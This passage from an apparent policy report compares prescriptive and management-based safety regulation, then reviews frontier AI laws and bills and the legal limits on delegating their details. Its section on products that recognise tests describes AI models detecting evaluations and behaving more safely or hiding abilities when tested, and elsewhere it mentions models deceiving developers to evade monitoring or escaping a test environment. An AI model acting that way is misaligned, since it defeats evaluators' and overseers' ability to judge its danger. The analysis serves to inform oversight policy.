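Firms can also tune a product to a test without breaking the law. A 2014 study found that 15 diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road, though each had passed its laboratory test. Some of that gap came from designs that worked well only under test conditions. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes a related weakness in American fuel economy rules. The rules set a lower target for light trucks than for cars, so manufacturers redesigned large cars to count as light trucks and sold far more sport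 utility vehicles. Manufacturers met both targets, but the country burned more fuel than legislators had intended.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. Walls had to give "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, but builders no longer had to follow a set design. Builders tried cheaper materials, including smooth cladding with no drainage gap behind it. From 1995, a change in the timber standard also let them use framing with no treatment against rot. Water got in behind the cladding and the frames began to decay.

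In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had been affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion (about US$8 billion at the time). The number of homes was very uncertain, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, partly because rot can stay hidden inside a wall for years.

*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* explains that neither builders nor officials had enough experience with the new materials to know whether they would keep water out. The National Academies also blame the wording of the standards, which was so vague that regulators struggled to make sure buildings met them. An official deciding whether a wall had adequate resistance to water had little to go on except the builder's word and a few years without visible damage.

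Engineers can work out why a particular wall rotted, but that does not prove that the form of the code caused New Zealand's crisis, because other things changed at the same time. The country let private firms certify buildings, and architects began to favor houses without the wide eaves that keep rain off the walls. Vancouver and the surrounding region had a similar crisis in the same period, with repair costs of around C$4 billion, even though the Canadian code was still mostly prescriptive. This makes it more likely that new designs and poor checking caused much of the damage in both places. New Zealand's vague code probably made the mistakes harder to stop.

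### Plans written for the inspector

Offshore workers use "pencil-whipping" to mean paperwork that describes a safety system nobody uses, according to the National Academies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what its author already wanted to believe.

The best-known example is a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The plane's recent safety case should have identified the danger that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified,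 yet the Ministry of Defence accepted their work.

Firms can also change their operations to escape a planning duty. Some small companies moved hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the amount that would have required a risk plan, according to research that the National Academies cite. Some of the chemicals ended up in less safe conditions, so the duty increased the risk there. A frontier AI law with a computing threshold could give developers a similar incentive to stay below it.

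Inspectors need more skill to spot an empty safety plan than a missing valve. When the American pipeline regulator began requiring operators to manage the risks of their own pipelines, many inspectors, especially those from state agencies, were used to working through a checklist. The regulator also struggled to hire people who could judge a management program, because private companies paid more. Its Canadian counterpart took nearly a year to audit one operator's management systems. The American offshore regulator tried to reduce its need for staff by making operators hire independent auditors, but it then needed people who could judge the auditors.

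Regulators have disagreed about whether to make plans easier to check by prescribing more of their contents. The American pipeline regulator has added detail over the years because operators found the original duty ambiguous. Britain's offshore regulator has resisted this because it fears that operators given too many instructions will stop taking responsibility for safety. Both concerns are reasonable. The British approach is practical only because the regulator's staff read each safety case before accepting it, then spend days on a platform talking to workers and watching them work. An agency without such staff would do better to ask for specific things it can check.

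### Prescriptive rules also fail

Supporters of goal-based law can fairly reply that prescriptive regimes have also failed terribly. Piper Alpha burned under detailed equipment rules. The United States also relied mainly on detailed rules in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government required offshore operators to run a safety management program only after that disaster. Both disasters involved a combination of failures that a list of required equipment did not cover.

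They can also argue that inspection matters more than the form of the law. The second fall in *Salmonella* on chicken fits this view, as does the cleanup of the Charles River in Boston. The EPA set a goal of making the river clean enough for swimming by 2005, and water quality improved a great deal. Coglianese and Nash summarize work by researchers who attributed much of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement actions that followed.

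Both kinds of law need inspection, but in different amounts. According to the National Academies, the American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they carried out over 20,000 inspections a year. Each inspector could average about 160 a year only because much of the work is checking standard items on a list. Nobody could carefully review 160 safety cases a year. A government that chooses a goal-based law without paying for expert staff may therefore get less safety than it would from a cruder list of rules.

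The comparison also depends on what inspectors can check. An untrained person with a checklist can confirm that a platform has enough lifeboats, but cannot tell whether the crew could use them in a fire. Adding inspectors will not fix a rule that omits the main danger, and a vague duty will not help if nobody can tell whether a firm has met it. The record supports combining specific rules for known dangers with a duty to look for others, as Britain's offshore regulator and many of its foreign counterparts do.

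### When the product can recognize the test

The Volkswagen case is the most worrying precedent for AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognize a safety test without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

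A model may recognize that a question looks artificial and still answer it normally. But if it behaves more safely when it detects a test, or hides an ability, the results will understate how dangerous it is. Volkswagen's managers could have found out the truth by asking their engineers, but an AI developer might be as mistaken as its regulator about how dangerous its model is.

Road tests exposed Volkswagen, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to watch what a model does in ordinary use. This can work for common behavior, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. It works much less well for rare behavior, because a model might never face a real chance to help with a biological weapon during the months it is watched. The West Virginia researchers could also obtain the cars and drive them wherever they liked without asking Volkswagen, which outside testers can't do with an unreleased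 AI model.

Paper safety is also a danger for AI, and Feakins and colleagues think early work on AI safety cases makes it more likely. Developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. In older industries, engineers start building a safety case when design begins and keep revising it until they retire the product. Much of the AI work instead focuses on the decision to release a finished model, and its case for safety is in effect that testers have not found a problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and not just because they did not crash in tests.

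This criticism is especially important if models can recognize when they are being tested, since a clean result is then weaker evidence. A better safety case would also explain which hazardous material the developer removed from the training data, which safeguards would still work if the model misbehaved, and what would make the developer withdraw the model. But AI developers understand their models less well than aircraft engineers understand engines, so they may have to rely more on tests for now. A legislature could require this fuller safety case without assuming that it will settle whether a model is safe.

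New Zealand's experience applies to AI in a more limited way. Thousands of builders used the same untried materials before anyone saw the damage. There are far fewer frontier developers, but they could all adopt the same safety technique and discover only later that it fails. A flaw in a model might show up sooner than rot in a wall, since millions of people use the model every day. But a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could stay hidden for as long as the model is in use.

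Other problems matter less for frontier AI. Small gas utilities complained that they had too few engineers to write a risk plan, but the largest AI developers can easily afford the staff. The small number of developers also makes close supervision more realistic. British and Norwegian offshore regulators together oversee hundreds of installations, while a frontier AI regulator might have only about a dozen major releases to review each year. The regulator could spend weeks on each release if it could hire people who understand the developer's argument well enough to find its flaws.

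## What frontier AI laws and bills require

California's SB 1047, the first frontier safety bill to pass an American legislature, was stricter than any of the state laws that followed. The bill, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

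Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly and completely. Like the double-hull rule for tankers, the shutdown requirement was prescriptive, because it specified the safeguard but left the engineering to the company. The duty was hard to word because a developer can switch off copies on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators therefore limited it to models under the developer's control. This made compliance possible but excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop.

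SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. His point about size is fair, but regulating models by where they are used does not work well for weapons assistance, because the danger comes from what a user can get out of a general-purpose model, wherever the developer sells it. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, still selected models by the size of the training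 run. Its duties differed from the vetoed bill's much more than its coverage did.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its central duty, to publish and follow a safety framework, is management-based. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the law's emphasis on transparency was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. Most of the other duties are prescriptive but concern paperwork more than engineering. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from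 models they use internally.

SB 53 does not require any particular test, an outside audit or a means of shutdown, and it gives no official the power to hold back a model. The framework duty is also loose, because the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" a list of tasks, including the use of outside assessors. A company could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses them, but if it promises to use them, it has to keep the promise. The law therefore demands the most from companies that promise the most, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

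New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law drops the ban and matches California's law on most points, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and requires large developers to register with a new state office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

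Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model, but requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year. This is the most important difference among the three laws. An auditor with access to a company's records can find out whether the company follows its own framework, which the public usually cannot do.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets stronger duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The company must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

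Most of these are management duties or broad duties, but the evaluation requirement is partly prescriptive. Companies covered by the EU Act must conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, as part of the evaluation. SB 53 requires covered developers to explain their approach to testing, but not to test. Neither law specifies which tests to use, though a voluntary EU code of practice gives more detail.

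The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Companies that put a model on the EU market before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026, and can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American state has given an official a comparable power over frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members of each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It began as part of their Great American AI Act draft, which they split into separate bills so that different committees could work on them.

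The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Follow a published safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register; report on internal risks |
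| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain an independent verification organization |

A company leaves the lowest tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending conditions. One that spent $5 billion on research but had not yet sold anything would therefore need no safety framework, even if it used a very capable model internally. Replacing "and" with "or" between the two conditions would close this gap.

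The framework duty copies California's definition of a framework and its requirement that developers write, implement, comply with and publish one. One wording change makes the duty stronger, because the framework must explain how the developer "carries out" tasks such as using a third party to assess risk. A developer would find it harder to comply by admitting that it seldom does these tasks. A Commerce Department official would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

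The reporting duties are mostly prescriptive. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident such as a theft of model weights, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deadline would be 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The registration form covers only such matters as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and no official judges whether the model is safe, as one might under a licensing system.

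Independent verification organizations would make that judgment, assessing very large developers at least every six months. They would decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This broad duty is a cost-benefit test with a serious flaw.

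Suppose that a model brings $100 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes under the bill's definition. Now suppose that a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe, preventing $25 billion of expected harm. A duty of reasonable care would almost certainly require the safeguard, but the bill's definition would not, because the model passes without it. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the definition allows. A better definition would also count it as a failure to omit a safeguard that was clearly worth its cost.

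A bad assessment would have limited direct consequences. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and 30 days to report to the Commerce Department. But the bill itself does not make it a violation to reject the verifier's recommendations. The department would write the rules on when a developer must correct a problem.

### Emergency orders and preemption

The strongest provision of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with certain weapons, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful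 human oversight, or by escaping human control.

The secretary could act quickly by issuing a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, so a model could stay off the market for up to 135 days before the secretary had to justify a renewal with new findings.

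Until a final order replaced a provisional order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Six weeks is a long time for a company to wait for fuller review while its main product is off the market. But if a model really was helping someone prepare an attack, it could do irreversible damage while lawyers argued over an injunction.

The trigger needs better drafting because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, so the definition, read literally, covers almost any model that poses one today, even if the harm is unlikely to occur for years. A court would probably give "imminent" some weight, but the drafters could specify how soon and how likely the harm must be.

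The power is also discretionary. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary only has to consider issuing an order. A president who opposed restrictions could tell the secretary to do nothing. The bill guards better against overuse than against inaction, because it bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds by other means. That protection matters because the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

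The preemption clause stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. "New" could mean passed after the federal law or additional to it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, which supports the second reading. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws.

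The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws about model development. Trahan's office said the freeze would reach AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AB 2013 would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because it is not about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

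The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply from enactment, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework duty months before the federal duty replaced it. Verification would come later still, because a very large developer would have up to a year after the department licensed the first suitable verifier. Drafters could avoid the enforcement gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

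### Congress after the 2026 election

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but neither house had passed the bill by early December. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. The November election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

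Trahan is already rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers that use AI to build further models with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text.

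A federal floor is easy to apply to a single number. A 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would replace California's weaker 15-day deadline. The floor is harder to apply to a state law with stricter audits but looser reporting, so the bill would have to specify whether judges should compare whole laws or individual duties. Comparing individual duties would protect more state rules but leave developers with more combinations of rules to follow.

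In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill's binding language was still to be drafted, so the exact form of its duties was open.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to make preventing catastrophic risks an aim of product design. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. In *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, Stan (2026) lists the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

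The blocking power would make the Senate's duty of care much stronger, because an official could judge a developer's precautions before release instead of leaving a court to judge them after an accident. But Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, so the next round of legislation may not start from their version.

An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, goes further on testing. It would require developers above the 10^26 threshold to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing a model. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would require participation but leave the design of the tests to the department. It would still control which systems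 are covered, because any new definition of a covered system would need a joint resolution.

Democratic majorities do not guarantee a law. Under the Senate's usual rules, Democrats need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted and every Democrat supported the override. Trahan therefore has a practical reason to keep Obernolte's support, even if her party could pass a stronger bill in the House without him.

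### The White House and the industry

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The main argument for one is that conflicting state laws would raise costs and slow American companies without making anyone much safer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a law for a handful of frontier developers would cost.

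The administration has opposed even fairly mild state rules. Utah's HB 286, from Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have protected whistleblowers. Its main addition to the California model was a child protection plan for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. HB 286 left safety methods largely to developers, so the White House cannot have been objecting only to detailed technical rules.

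In early June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint, which combines duties for frontier developers with federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI has separately supported mandatory testing by CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of it depends on. A company cannot set up public institutions by itself, and a law has to come first. But if a legislature enacted the preemption before those institutions existed, it would remove state duties and put little in their place.

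### Stricter proposals

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for standards and for independent checks that developers meet them, that specific systems are safe and that companies' general safety practices are sound. Because no private market for such checks exists yet, the group wants the government to do them at first and gradually hand them over to approved private bodies. The FRONTIER Act instead delays the verification duty until the department has licensed a verifier with room for a client. The group's plan could start sooner if the government had the staff, but CAISI's small budget makes that doubtful for now.

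Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar describes it as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Supporters can argue that audits and waiting periods make sense only if people can still correct mistakes, which would be impossible with a system beyond human control.

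A ban is the most prescriptive form of law in one sense, because no safeguard would make the forbidden product legal. But officials would have to recognize an uncontrollable system before a company finished building it, since waiting for a clear demonstration would defeat the purpose. Legislators could instead limit computing power, which is easy to measure. However, such a limit would also cover harmless models and may miss dangerous ones that need less computing. Opponents also argue that an American ban would let less careful countries build such systems first. That objection is weaker if other leading countries adopt the same limit and can check that everyone obeys it.

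### How Anthropic's position changed

One developer, Anthropic, has shifted its position considerably. In July 2024, it asked California to remove much of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm had occurred, and to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After amendments met some of its objections, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, it supported SB 53, which required several transparency practices that Anthropic says it had followed for years.

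By June 2026, Anthropic considered transparency insufficient. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test their most capable models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine the models and publish a review. The government would also have some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

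The proposed testing duty specifies which risks a developer must examine but lets the developer choose the tests. The same division suits weapons testing in general. The duty would apply more widely than the FRONTIER Act, because its thresholds are 10^25 operations and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. But Anthropic proposed giving developers 15 days to report incidents, five times as long as New York and the FRONTIER Act allow.

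Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in an essay published with the framework. He wrote that AI was advancing very fast while legislation moved very slowly, and he warned that serious biological and autonomy risks might soon follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In October, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would let a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. It would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

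Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
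5. Developers meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance further.

The waiting period is the clearest prescriptive rule in these proposals. It is meant to give researchers time for testing and security work, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The thresholds would be performance standards, and they may be the hardest part to write because they need a measure of safety that is still meaningful for a model more capable than any before it.

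Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is voluntary, and Anthropic decides when it has made enough progress to end the delay. But the company gives something up by waiting, which makes the proposal more credible.

Critics disagree about whether the principles are strong enough. Casar wants a ban instead, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptably small. It also notes that he presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption. That opposition may conflict with Anthropic's October draft, depending on how many state laws the draft would override.

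Anthropic has commercial reasons to favor some of these duties. It already does much of the testing and reporting it wants the law to require, so a law would burden it less than rivals that do not. A waiting period would also stop competitors from gaining on Anthropic while it paused. These motives are a reason to check the details of the proposals, but they do not make the proposals wrong. The waiting period would also restrict Anthropic's own research at a time when a faster company might overtake it.

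### The pattern across the texts

The table classifies the main duties in the enacted laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Duty | Form | Enacted laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Management-based | California, New York, Illinois | Large developers |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Management-based | EU | Through the framework |
| Carry out adversarial testing | Prescriptive practice, open method | EU | No separate duty |
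| Report serious incidents | Prescriptive if there is a fixed deadline | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours; EU: no fixed number of days | All frontier developers: 72 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor | Prescriptive | Illinois | Large developers |
| Register with an agency | Prescriptive | New York | Large developers |
| Have a verifier judge whether safeguards are adequate | Prescriptive duty to hire; broad test of adequacy | None | Very large developers |
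| Obey an order to restrict a model | Case-by-case command | EU | All frontier developers |

Every enacted law here relies mainly on management-based regulation. The hard prescriptions mostly cover what developers must report, when, and whom they must give access. None of the American statutes specifies a safety test, a passing score or a waiting period. This fits the theory that legislators should prescribe what they can judge and leave technical methods open, but politics also explains it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both restricted the release of dangerous models. One governor vetoed SB 1047, and another negotiated the restriction out of the RAISE Act. The enacted laws are therefore weak evidence that legislators themselves preferred a purely management-based approach.

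The proposals of 2026 mostly keep the safety framework and add outside checks and a power to stop a model. They differ most over who should hold that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model first and face a court later, while Anthropic's October draft would require the department to persuade a judge first. The secretary could respond faster to a real emergency, but a judge would better protect against an administration that wanted to punish a company or favor its rival. A bill could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary stop a model for a week or two and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

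## Who writes the detail and keeps it current

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of its detail to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three rules that the under secretary would have to write within 180 days. They would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, terms for licensing and overseeing independent verification organizations, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger further duties. Congress could instead have written these details into the bill, adopted the work of a technical standards body, or left more to the verifiers.

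### Four possible authors

| Author | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Slow; may not return to a subject for years | General | Strong: recorded votes and elections | Lobbying from all sides, much of it in public |
| Agency | Months to years for a binding rule | Deep if it can hire | To the president, the courts and congressional committees | High if it depends on companies for information |
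| Standards body | Usually years | Deep, but mostly from companies | Weak | High, because taking part is expensive |
| Private verifier | Weeks or months | Deep and current if it pays well | To the government that licenses it and the client that pays it | Very high if the developer picks it |

Agencies are usually faster than Congress, but often not by much. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. A 180-day deadline is therefore ambitious, and the Coast Guard missed a looser one for tanker rules by years. Congress can speed this up by shortening the comment period or exempting a rule from White House review. An agency can also skip steps for good cause. In October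 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain AI chips to China.

The government's main source of AI expertise is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

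Capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the interests of a group it deals with, usually the firms it regulates. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture seldom requires bribery. A regulator that relies on companies for technical information finds it hard not to defer to them. Ball is at least as worried about capture by groups outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on it. This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, but a much weaker one against an office that can act only on catastrophic risk, because a rule on testing for biological weapons would do little to protect a law firm's business from AI.

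### What a delegation has to survive in court

A statute that leaves the details to someone else raises four legal questions: whether Congress gave enough guidance, whether it clearly authorized what the agency did, who decides what an unclear word means, and whether a private body has taken over a public power.

The Supreme Court tests whether a statute gives an agency enough guidance by asking whether it contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has accepted very general principles, including an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable". It last struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle in 1935, in two decisions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026).

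Opponents of delegation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would end this leniency. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets every quarter. The statute sets no maximum and requires only "sufficient" funding, which the challengers called an unlimited power to tax. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, kept the old test. She read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC must collect enough to fund the program but no more than it needs, and she noted that the statute describes which services to support and for whom. Under her reading, a statute passes if it makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its power.

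The FRONTIER Act's rule on safety frameworks would probably pass the current legal test easily, because the bill defines catastrophic risk with numbers and lists the subjects a framework must cover. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in the FCC case with two colleagues, would demand more. In a 2019 dissent, he wrote that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only to fill in the details. A cautious drafter can come close to meeting that stricter test by setting the acceptable level of risk in the statute and letting the agency work out how to measure it.

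Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the EPA from making power companies shift away from coal. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held that an emergency power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs, as Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. The justices disagreed about when and how the doctrine applies, but a majority is still willing to use it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026).

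This could limit how the under secretary uses the power to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks. Those words ordinarily cover a rule that each company name in its framework the tests it relies on. Requiring every company to promise there that it will not release a model scoring above a fixed level on a biology test goes much further, because it could keep an industry's main products off the market. A developer could plausibly argue that Congress never clearly granted such a power. If Congress wants the under secretary to have it, the bill should say so plainly.

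Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading counts only as far as they find it persuasive. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an energy law that covered "small electric motors". In 2010, the Energy Department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, and the court deferred to the department. The statute contained no instruction to define the term, so the same rule would be harder to defend today.

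An express instruction to define a term largely avoids the problem, because the agency is then using a power that Congress gave it. The FRONTIER Act includes such an instruction for changes to models and frameworks, but not for "loss of control", one of the incidents a developer must report. If a model gets out of its test environment for ten minutes before engineers shut it down, it is unclear whether the developer has lost control of it. The under secretary could try to settle this under the general power to carry out the Act, but a judge might disagree. Courts still defer to an agency's factual and technical judgments after *Loper Bright*, so judges are less likely to second-guess how the under secretary designs a test.

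Giving power to private bodies raises a separate difficulty. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a replacement under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court relied partly on the same distinction in the FCC case, because a private company estimates each quarter how much the phone fund needs, but the FCC makes the decision.

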